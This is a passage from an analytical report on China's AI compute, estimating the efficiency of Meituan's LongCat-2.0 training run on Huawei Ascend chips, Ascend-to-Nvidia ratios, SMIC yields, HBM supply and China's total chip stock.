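At that speed, 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 34 days, close to Cunningham's estimate of 33. The uptime range gives 28 to 52 days. Cunningham's estimate corresponds to about 41 million accelerator-hours. An early version of Meituan's model card gives the total as "millions of accelerator-hours", which is consistent with that figure only if it means tens of millions.

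Meituan's technical blog put pre-training at more than a month, according to *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary by the browser company Tabbit, which warns that it could not recheck the original. If the figure is right, training used at most about 21% of the chips' peak capacity, since 50,000 chips of this speed could perform 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days at their peak. This limit doesn't depend on Cunningham's assumptions. An Nvidia cluster with 40% utilisation and 90% uptime would reach 36%. If Meituan had 50,000 complete 910Cs, the limit would be about 10%.

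About 10,000 H100s running at 36% of their peak speed could have done the same run in 33 days. Meituan therefore needed roughly five of its chips for each H100, although an H100's rated peak speed is only 2.6 times that of a 910B.

Failures may not have been the main cause of this low efficiency. Meituan's previous large model, LongCat-Flash, had 560 billion parameters, with an average of 27 billion active. According to *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), Meituan trained it on 20 trillion tokens within 30 days, with an uptime of 98.48% on tens of thousands of accelerators. The training took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third as much as LongCat-2.0. Meituan didn't name those chips either, and Tech Buzz China suspects it was already moving to Chinese hardware. If uptime was similarly high for LongCat-2.0, its utilisation was probably closer to 20% than to 30%.

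#### How Meituan made it work

LongCat-2.0 took about three years of work. According to Tech Buzz China, Meituan's engineers began adapting their training software to Chinese chips in July 2023 and met the manufacturer every week. They completed their first full training run around the Lunar New Year of 2024. When they first tried to use 10,000 chips, the scheduling program crashed before training began because the number representing the job's total memory was too large for it to store.

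Limited memory also made training harder. The parameters of LongCat-2.0 and the records needed to update them take up at least 19 terabytes, at 12 bytes per parameter. Without counting intermediate results, one copy would fill 300 chips with 64 gigabytes each, or 240 H800s. Meituan saved memory by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them when the backward pass needed them. Recalculating takes time but doesn't count towards utilisation, which may be one reason utilisation was low.

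At this scale, random bit flips in memory also became common. Meituan rewrote its routines so that the same calculation always gives exactly the same result, which makes corrupted results easier to detect by repeating the calculation. One rewritten attention routine ran 20 to 70 times slower than the normal version until engineers redesigned it.

Meituan also changed the model itself. Its engineers started from a DeepSeek method in which each token attends only to the most relevant earlier tokens. The data for those tokens is scattered through memory, and *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fetching it used only about 4.5% of the memory bandwidth of Meituan's chips. A chip could have about 50 memory requests in progress at once, but fetching one token's data took only three, and these were only three-quarters full. The engineers therefore reserved part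 of the selection for neighbouring tokens, whose data the chip can read in long stretches.

#### What outsiders can check

The paper by Zan and colleagues is the closest thing to a technical report on LongCat-2.0. It confirms the model's size but refers to the hardware only as "our AI accelerators". According to Cunningham, Meituan has not disclosed the run's exact duration, utilisation, failure rate or time lost to saving and restarting.

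The press has reported a 1.5-fold increase in utilisation and a reduction of at least 70% in daily failures. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* attributes these improvements to Meituan, while Cunningham attributes similar figures to Huawei. Neither figure comes with a starting value, so they don't show how efficient the run was. A 1.5-fold increase in utilisation could be a rise from 13% to 20% or from 30% to 45%.

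Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint to recover from a training problem, and that the model's error never jumped beyond recovery. That would be a considerable achievement for a cluster of this size, but outsiders can't confirm it. Meituan has released the model's weights, so others can measure its size and ability, but they can't tell from these which chips trained it.

Cunningham finds Meituan's account technically feasible and internally consistent. The compute, number of chips, memory shortage and network all fit together, which would be hard to fake. Meituan most likely completed the run on Chinese chips, at an efficiency well below that of a good Nvidia cluster.

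The model is good but not among the best. In Meituan's own tests, it scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6. TechRadar noted that the main independent rankings did not yet include it. According to Cunningham, later independent tests placed it below the leading models, near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Other Chinese companies have used domestic chips for training. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) mentions that Baidu used its own Kunlun chips to train an existing model further and that Ant Group used a mix of Chinese and Nvidia chips. Neither run has a known compute estimate.

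### DeepSeek's experience with Ascend

DeepSeek, one of China's most capable developers, tried to train R2 on Ascend chips and failed. It isn't publicly known how many chips it used or how far the run got, so it isn't clear whether the hardware, the software or a lack of time was to blame. Meituan's success suggests that the problems can be solved, but Meituan had been working on them since 2023.

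Ascend's role in training DeepSeek V4 is unclear. When DeepSeek released a preview on 24 April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Ascend, and Reuters later reported that some of the training had run on Ascend chips. In its statement, Huawei didn't specify whether "training" meant pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or generating synthetic data. A month after the release, a DeepSeek product manager told investors that developers were using Chinese chips for training only in "selected small experimental settings", according to Tech Buzz China. If that included DeepSeek's own work, V4's pre-training almost certainly ran on other chips.

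In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told potential investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The figures come from a leaked transcript of the meeting that circulated online. Bloomberg then reported that DeepSeek had paused a further funding round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. This suggests that the transcript is broadly genuine, but it doesn't confirm the figures.

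In theory, 16,000 chips would have been enough to pre-train V4-Pro. If they were 910Cs running at 18% of peak performance, as in Cunningham's estimate for LongCat-2.0, they could perform 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about eight weeks. But Liang referred specifically to the Ascend 950 series. Huawei began producing the 950PR in volume only in early 2026, which would have left very little time to pre-train a model for release in April.

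The chips are better suited to DeepSeek's other work, such as serving its models and post-training. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran the smaller V4-Flash model. Demand for DeepSeek's paid services is perhaps 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, so there could be capacity left for post-training. Separate groups of chips can generate attempts for reinforcement learning with little communication, and if one group fails, the others can continue.

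Cunningham believes that DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Moonshot reportedly used them for Kimi K3. This preference suggests that Ascend chips are still worse for such runs, because both companies have used Nvidia chips despite Beijing's pressure to buy domestic ones. However, they also have years of software written for Nvidia, and rewriting it would take engineers away from improving their models, so they might stay with Nvidia for some time even if Ascend became nearly as good.

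### How many Ascends equal one Nvidia chip

Liang's four-to-one ratio is reasonable for running models but too favourable to Huawei for training them. Cunningham compares Ascend chips with the GB300, which combines Nvidia's B300 chips with its CPUs.

| Measure | Ascend chips per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Arithmetic speed on paper, same precision | About 5 |
| Running models | 3–5 |
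| Training large models | 8–10 |

The ratio depends on how often a chip can reuse each parameter it reads from memory. At 8-bit precision, a parameter is one byte and needs two operations per token. A B300 can perform about 5,000 trillion operations a second but read only 8 trillion bytes, or 625 operations per byte. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it has to use each parameter it reads for about 312 tokens. An Ascend 950DT performs 1,000 trillion operations a second and reads 4 trillion bytes, so it needs only 125 tokens per parameter.

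When a model answers users, it generates one token at a time for each of them. Each time the chip reads the model's parameters from memory, it may use many of them for only a few dozen tokens, especially in a mixture-of-experts model, where each expert receives only some of the tokens. The chip also has to read the stored history of every conversation, so both chips spend much of their time waiting for memory, where Nvidia's advantage is only two to one. Other parts of the work, such as reading a long prompt, depend more on arithmetic. In Cunningham's model, the GB300's combined advantage over the 950DT is a factor of 2.9 to 3.3, and a wider comparison of systems gives a factor of 3 to 5.

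In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens together and can reuse each parameter many times, so arithmetic becomes the main limit and the ratio starts at about five to one. Differences in utilisation and uptime then widen it. Suppose an Nvidia cluster reaches 40% utilisation and 90% uptime, which is 36% of its peak, while an Ascend cluster reaches 30% utilisation and 75% uptime, which is 22.5% of its peak. The ratio then grows by a factor of 1.6, to about eight to one. If the Ascend cluster's uptime is 60% instead, the ratio doubles from its starting point to about ten to one.

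The ratio is similar for the 910C, which is faster than the 950DT at 16 bits but can't train in 8-bit floating point. For a developer who would use 8 bits on a B300 and 16 bits on a 910C, the B300 is 6.6 times as fast on paper, before any difference in efficiency.

LongCat-2.0 offers a rough check on these estimates. If its training run used 18% to 21% of its chips' peak compute, a 910C at the same utilization would deliver about 135 to 156 trillion FLOP/s. A B300 at 36% of its peak would deliver 900 trillion at 16 bits, or about six to seven times as much. Training on the B300 in 8 bits would double that ratio if the developer got the full speedup. The estimate of 8 to 10 is plausible because it falls between these values. However, it comes from a model rather than a test of the same job on both chips, and how long LongCat-2.0's training took is uncertain.

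Price also makes the Ascend more attractive for running models. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the Nvidia chip provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar. It therefore makes sense for Chinese developers to serve users on Ascends and keep their scarce Nvidia chips for training. Using more Ascends for inference could free Nvidia chips for large training runs, even if no Ascends were used for pre-training.

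### The scale reached so far

Tech Buzz China concluded from LongCat-2.0 and other recent models that export controls may no longer prevent China from training state-of-the-art models. LongCat-2.0 supports part of this claim because it shows that a company other than Huawei could probably complete a long training run on about 50,000 Chinese chips, six times as many as Huawei used for Pangu Ultra.

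Training compute did not increase, however, between Pangu Ultra and LongCat-2.0, which Meituan announced 14 months later. Both took about 10²⁵ FLOP, but by the estimates above, LongCat-2.0 took 1.7 million chip-days and Pangu Ultra about 630,000. Part of the difference comes from LongCat-2.0's mixture-of-experts design, which is harder to run efficiently but produces a better model for the same compute. Some of it may also come from Huawei's utilisation figure, which nobody else has checked.

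A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer close to the frontier. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if its training compute is among the ten largest at the time of its release, and LongCat-2.0 is far below that level. In November 2025, 22 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 54% chance that a Chinese frontier model would be trained mainly on Chinese chips before 2027, provided that a Chinese company had trained a frontier model at all. LongCat-2.0 would count as such a model only under a much looser definition of "frontier" than Epoch AI's.

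At the speed estimated for the LongCat-2.0 run, Meituan's cluster of 50,000 chips would need about four and a half years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for Grok 4. Finishing in 90 days would take about 900,000 chips of the same type, even if efficiency didn't fall as the cluster grew. The existing cluster could perform Kimi K3's 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 72 days, but no completed run of that size on Chinese chips is known.

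## How many AI chips China has and can make

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be about 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), compared with 23 million for Nvidia. The main limit on Chinese production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies can barely make yet. About half of the compute inside China came from abroad, legally or through smuggling.

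### Processor dies

SMIC makes processor dies by printing many copies of a design on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. Random defects ruin some of the copies. The share that work, called the yield, falls exponentially with the area of the die, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a process that yields 70% for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. For a die of 800 square millimetres, the same process would yield only:

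0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12%

This probably explains why Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is slower on paper than the 910C before it, at about 0.5 H100e compared with 0.76. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in the example, 18% of the larger dies would work, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get over three times as many good dies and about twice as much compute from each wafer.

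In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire interprets the lower speed as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips in volume. The smaller dies fit that interpretation, since Huawei would have had less reason to shrink them if SMIC's yields were high. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that SMIC's yields on its 7-nanometre process were below 50% in 2025, compared with 90% at TSMC.

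Low yields make each chip more expensive, but they limit output only if SMIC runs short of wafers, and it probably has enough. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer has room for roughly 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a 35% yield, about 50 of them would work, enough for 25 two-die chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.1 million Ascend 950s in 2026. If packaging ruined a fifth of the chips, making that many would take about 54,000 wafers, or 7% of SMIC's advanced capacity for the year.

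SMIC also makes phone processors and chips for other designers, but Huawei is building its own factories. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* cites an August 2025 Financial Times report that three of these factories could together produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. That depends on whether Huawei can get enough foreign equipment and raise its yields quickly.

Huawei's output up to 2025 is weak evidence of what SMIC can produce, because many of the dies came from TSMC. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies in breach of US export controls. By their count, it shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so these chips contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies in total. Even if a fifth of the TSMC dies were lost in packaging, the rest could have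 supplied all of these chips.

McGuire therefore thinks SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in these chips. Patel and colleagues disagree. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for about a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, though they expected a memory shortage to keep Huawei from finishing many of those chips. They also expected Huawei to run out of TSMC dies by about the middle of 2026. The Ascend 950 is a better test of what SMIC can make, because Huawei probably depends on SMIC for most of that chip's dies.

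### High-bandwidth memory

China got most of its HBM by buying ahead of the US controls of December 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that it acquired 13 million stacks. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the controls' announcement and enforcement.

Epoch AI calculates how much of this was left for Huawei at the start of 2026. It assumes that each stack holds 16 gigabytes, that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and that 80% of chips survive packaging. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used the stockpile for about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each:

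acquired: 13 million × 16 × 0.8 = 166 million gigabytes

used: (300,000 × 64 + 610,000 × 128) ÷ 0.8 = 122 million gigabytes

The remaining 45 million gigabytes would supply 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025 and saved some of the stockpile. It infers the amount of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung products, and calls the result highly speculative. In its model, Huawei uses up the stockpile in 2026.

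CXMT is supposed to replace the foreign supply of HBM, but in late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT had given several chip designers samples of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's H200, and planned limited production by the end of the year. Only about 20–30% of its stacks worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E also performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

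Earlier reports described slow progress on CXMT's HBM3 but a large shift of its capacity to HBM. Both can be true, because a company can convert production lines well before it gets many good stacks from them. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relayed a Korean report that the HBM3 was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production that year. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* relayed another Korean report that CXMT was converting about 20% of its memory output to HBM. That share of its roughly 300,000 wafers a month would be about 60,000, twice what SemiAnalysis expected for the end of 2026.

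CXMT also has a commercial reason to convert production to HBM slowly. Its gross margin was about 85% in the first half of 2026, when almost all its sales were ordinary memory. With every wafer it moves to HBM, it gives up some of that profit to make units that mostly fail. The government may want HBM badly enough to cover the lost profit, but the prospectus for CXMT's July stock-market listing does not include an HBM project.

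Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around this shortage, so only the 950DT version needs fast HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the memory found in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor dies to be HBM.

Tom's Hardware and Huawei both call the 950PR's memory HBM, though Huawei doesn't name the manufacturer. Epoch AI's explanation is more convincing, because Huawei plans to ship 750,000 of these chips in 2026. If they all used HBM, a Chinese supplier would have to be making it in a volume nobody has detected.

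The 950PR is usable for training but not ideal. It has the same memory bandwidth as the 910B, which Huawei apparently used to train Pangu Ultra. But the 950PR's processor is faster, so it would spend more of its time waiting for data.

### Packaging

In the last stage, a packaging company mounts the processor dies and memory on an interposer. One bad connection can waste all the parts, and a package with more dies has more connections that can fail. Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have done it for foreign chipmakers for decades. It doesn't treat packaging as the limit on Huawei's output, and says its estimates would be upper bounds if packaging were the limit.

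Packaging will matter more in later generations. Huawei plans to quadruple speed between the 950 and the 970, due in 2028, but SMIC's next process would fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. If Huawei changed nothing else, it would need about 3.3 times as much silicon in each package to reach that speed. SMIC would then have to supply many more working dies per chip, and its wafers could become scarce after all.

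### Epoch AI's production model

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output from how many chips each source of memory can support. The last column gives that output in H100 equivalents (H100e), counting each 950 as 0.51 and each 910C as 0.76.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
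| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

The total is close to Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000 H100e for Huawei. Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips amount to 23 million H100e, 26 times as much. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is worth about 0.6 H100e on average, compared with 3.9 for Nvidia's. Even at the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, Huawei's output would be only 6% of Nvidia's.

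The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM has the weakest support. Epoch AI assumes that XMC, a smaller manufacturer in Wuhan, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. But XMC has been building its production line since early 2024, and Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that it had produced anything. If neither company delivered usable HBM in 2026, Huawei's total would fall by only 14%, to about 760,000 H100e, because most of the year's chips use other memory.

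Chinese HBM matters much more after 2026, when the foreign stockpile is gone. Epoch AI models the following years with these inputs:

| Assumption | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafers per month at year-end | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Nvidia's share of the world's HBM | 52% | 44% | 44% |

The model also assumes that five months pass between the start of work on a memory wafer and the finished AI chip. Wafers started after July therefore don't count towards that year's chips. With no delay, and with capacity at 30,000 wafers a month throughout 2026 rather than only at year-end, the model would give about four times as many chips with Chinese HBM.

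With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI breaks down the gap between the two companies into the amount of usable HBM and the amount of compute per gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

In this model, Huawei's memory shortage eases quickly, but Nvidia's chips do much more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory. By 2028, Huawei's weaker chips limit it nearly as much as its smaller memory supply. The gap is smaller in total memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models. By that measure, Huawei's output would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

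The 1% figure for Huawei excludes smuggled HBM and all chips with slower memory, and the slower-memory chips make up half of the units expected in 2026. Smuggling is unlikely to bring Huawei close to Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Judging by Huawei's latest plans, chips with slower memory could add more than Epoch AI allows for.

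Epoch AI's scenario for 2030 is rough and deliberately optimistic. In it, Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month, well above one estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100 equivalents that year, still fewer than Nvidia is expected to make in 2026.

### Huawei's newer plans

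Huawei changed its plans in September 2026 and now expects the first Ascend 960 to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than previously planned, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. The preliminary specifications below for the 960 and 980 come from DonanımHaber's *Huawei’nin hedefinde Nvidia’nın çip imparatorluğu var*. The 970's speed is an estimate based on Huawei's earlier plan to double speed with each generation.

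| Chip | Planned release | Peak 4-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2,000 | 96 or 144 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 4,000 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 8,000 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 8,000 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 28,000 | 384 | 38.4 |

Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's best chip in 2027, Rubin (35,000 trillion FLOP/s), to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's best, the Ascend 950. The early arrival of Huawei's 960DT cuts that ratio to about 9, and the 960PR could halve it again.

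However, launching the 960DT early may not increase the total computing power Huawei can produce. With 288 gigabytes of HBM, Huawei could make either one 960DT or three of the smaller 950DTs, and the three together would have 1.5 times the arithmetic speed of the 960DT. While HBM is scarce, the 960DT is mainly useful to customers who need more memory and speed per chip.

The 960PR could make more difference. DonanımHaber describes its memory as HBM, but its bandwidth is only a quarter of the 960DT's, which suggests that Huawei again plans to use slower memory that is easier to get. If the chip's 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed, as with the 960DT, each chip is equivalent to about 2 H100e. Half a million would then have as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2028, though they would be less efficient for training than the H100e figure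 suggests.

Huawei's newer plans also affect the 2030 scenario. Epoch AI assumed that the 980 would reach 16,000 trillion FLOP/s at 4 bits, but Huawei now plans 28,000 trillion with the same amount of memory. Measured by 4-bit speed, the estimate would rise to 21–32 million H100e. At 8 bits, Huawei plans only 7,200 trillion, slightly less than Epoch AI's assumption implies, so the estimate would fall to 11–16 million. The lower range is the better guide for training, which still rarely uses 4-bit arithmetic.

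Huawei eventually hopes to stack two layers of processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography machines. Huawei is starting with phone chips because small dies have higher yields. If 70% of small dies work, about half of two-layer stacks would have two good dies. With 800-square-millimetre dies, only about 1% of stacks would, unless the manufacturer tested the dies before stacking. Epoch AI expects the first stacked Ascend in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first stacked chip.

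### How other estimates compare

The estimates for 2026 differ widely in the number of chips, but all of them put Huawei far below Nvidia. The last column divides each estimate by Epoch AI's figure of 23 million H100e for Nvidia.

| Estimate | Ascend chips in 2026 | H100e | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 300,000 | 230,000 | 1% |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 630,000 | 3% |
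| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 4% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 1.3 million | 6% |
| Patel and colleagues, unlimited HBM | Over 5 million | 3.8 million | 17% |

Although their totals differ, Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI both expected Chinese HBM to support roughly 250,000 chips in 2026. The difference comes from the stockpile, smuggling and the 950PR. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of that year. They also dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei built the 950PR around it. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis.

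The last row of the table shows how much the memory shortage limits Huawei's output. With unlimited HBM, Huawei could make about four times as much compute in 2026 as Epoch AI expects, but this would still be only a sixth of Nvidia's output.

McGuire finds that even in his high case, Huawei's compute output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, when Huawei would make 4 million chips. He assumed that all of them would be 950s. If they were 960DTs instead, Huawei's output would be about 4% of Nvidia's, so the 960DT's earlier launch could roughly stop the decline in that scenario. But 4 million 960DTs would need over a billion gigabytes of HBM, more than five times the whole stockpile of foreign HBM.

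Estimates of past production also vary. For 2025, the US Commerce Department expected 200,000 Chinese AI chips, people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 from Huawei, and SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimated about 800,000. Huawei's later statements support the higher figures. In September 2026, Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* reported more than 1,000 deployed Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs, which use the 910C. If each has 384 chips, these systems alone contain more than 384,000 910Cs. Huawei probably made most of them in 2025, since it had made few 910Cs before then.

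A Huawei executive said that by August 2025 the company had more than 238,000 Ascend cards in Guizhou province, with a total speed of 75.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to Geopolitechs. That is about 320 trillion FLOP/s per card, slower than a standard 910B. If Huawei was counting 16-bit speed, the cards had the combined speed of only about 77,000 H100s.

The same executive claimed that Chinese hardware companies could largely overcome the limits created by US controls. A year later, another senior executive, Eric Xu, said that Ascend was outselling Nvidia in China, but admitted that Huawei couldn't make enough chips even for Chinese customers, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Xu's sales claim is plausible and compatible with Epoch AI's low estimates, because Nvidia was selling very little in China by then and Huawei didn't need a large output to overtake it there.

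### Other Chinese chip designers

China's other designers have together sold nearly as many AI chips as Huawei, but their chips are much weaker. ChinaTalk counts about 1.2 million from nine companies, worth 204,000 H100e, compared with 1.25 million Huawei Ascends worth 701,000 H100e. The average chip from these nine companies is worth 0.17 H100e, about the same as Nvidia's H20.

| Designer | Chips sold | H100e |
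|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 195,000 | 36,700 |

Chinese chip companies other than Huawei can't add much to the national total while HBM is scarce, because many of them need memory from the same suppliers as Huawei. Any extra HBM that Cambricon gets from CXMT, for example, leaves less for Huawei. Epoch AI allows for this competition by lowering Huawei's share from 75% to 65% by 2028. Chips that use other kinds of memory avoid this shortage but still need wafers from SMIC or another Chinese foundry.

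Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI chip production, measured by compute. If that share holds in 2026, China will produce about 1.1 million H100e, or 5% of Nvidia's output. This comparison understates the American lead because it leaves out chips designed by Google, Amazon and AMD.

### China's total stock

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100e, of which 1.8 million are in China. The estimate covers chips sold or smuggled up to about the end of 2025, and its ranges are meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

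| Source | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The estimate for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. About 1.5 million of the imported chips are H20s, but these add the equivalent of only 224,000 H100s. The 116,000 H800s provide about half as much computing power as all the H20s and are far more useful for training.

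Smuggling is much harder to estimate. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses a median of 140,000 smuggled chips from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. For 2025, it ran a simulation that drew each uncertain input at random 200,000 times and got a median of 312,000 H100e. The median was 240,000 in an early version and rose by 30% when ChinaTalk raised the lower limit after news of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

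Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute is higher, with a median of 660,000 H100e through 2025 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using it instead would raise total compute in China from 1.8 to 2.0 million H100e. Smuggled chips may be harder to use in large clusters because Nvidia won't service them.

The number of rented chips is in one way even more uncertain, because no cloud company would tell ChinaTalk how much of its capacity Chinese customers use. Data centres in Southeast Asia account for most of the estimate, including one in Malaysia that Oracle runs for ByteDance. ChinaTalk thinks network delays between China and these sites make them unsuitable for large training runs. A reader objected that such delays hardly matter for training, which seems right, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with one another but not with the engineers in China. Rules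 against sending Chinese users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

A second ChinaTalk article estimated the compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also got about 2.8 million H100e. The two estimates were compared only after both were finished, but their ranges are so wide that such close agreement is partly luck. A Chinese government speech put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

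These totals fit Epoch AI's finding that about 10% of the AI compute sold or made since 2022 went to China and 72% to the United States. The 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates are in China make up 9% of the world total it uses, 20 million. Adding the rented chips brings the share to 14%.

China's share is probably falling. Nvidia's output in 2026 alone exceeds that world total of 20 million H100e. If China added 1.1 million H100e of its own chips in 2026 and smuggled in as much as in 2025, it would have about 3.2 million by the end of the year. The world would have at least 44 million, so China's share would be about 7% or less, not counting the few H200s that arrived. The American lead in total compute, the first factor in the compute ratio, was about 7 to 1 for the years since 2022 and is probably larger now.

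### What large H200 sales would change

Large imports are the only quick way for China to reverse this trend. In McGuire's scenario, Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The first year's sales alone would equal 3 million H100e, which is more than three times Huawei's expected output for 2026 and more than ChinaTalk's total for China, including rented chips.

McGuire calculates that China couldn't make that much compute in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. On Epoch AI's estimates, it would probably take longer. H200s would also give China more of the component it is shortest of, high-bandwidth memory. They come with HBM3E, which the United States doesn't allow companies to sell to China separately.

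If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided the first 3 million chips equally, each would get 750,000, slightly more than the estimated capacity of Anthropic's site in New Carlisle. A company that used all 750,000 for one 90-day run, at 40% utilisation and 90% uptime, could perform 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about four times the estimated training compute of Grok 4 and nearly 100 times that of Kimi K3.

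Nvidia actually sold far fewer H200s before it stopped shipping them in November 2026. If the reported number is right, even the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would equal two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

In the short term, H200 imports would mostly add to China's compute rather than replace Huawei's Ascend chips, because Huawei already can't meet demand. Over several years, they could slow Huawei down by giving developers less reason to adapt their software to Ascend. Beijing kept restricting imports after Washington approved the H200, which suggests it was willing to give up some compute to protect its own chipmakers. That counts against McGuire's view that Beijing was turning down the weaker H20 mainly to negotiate for something better.

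## Electricity and data-centre sites

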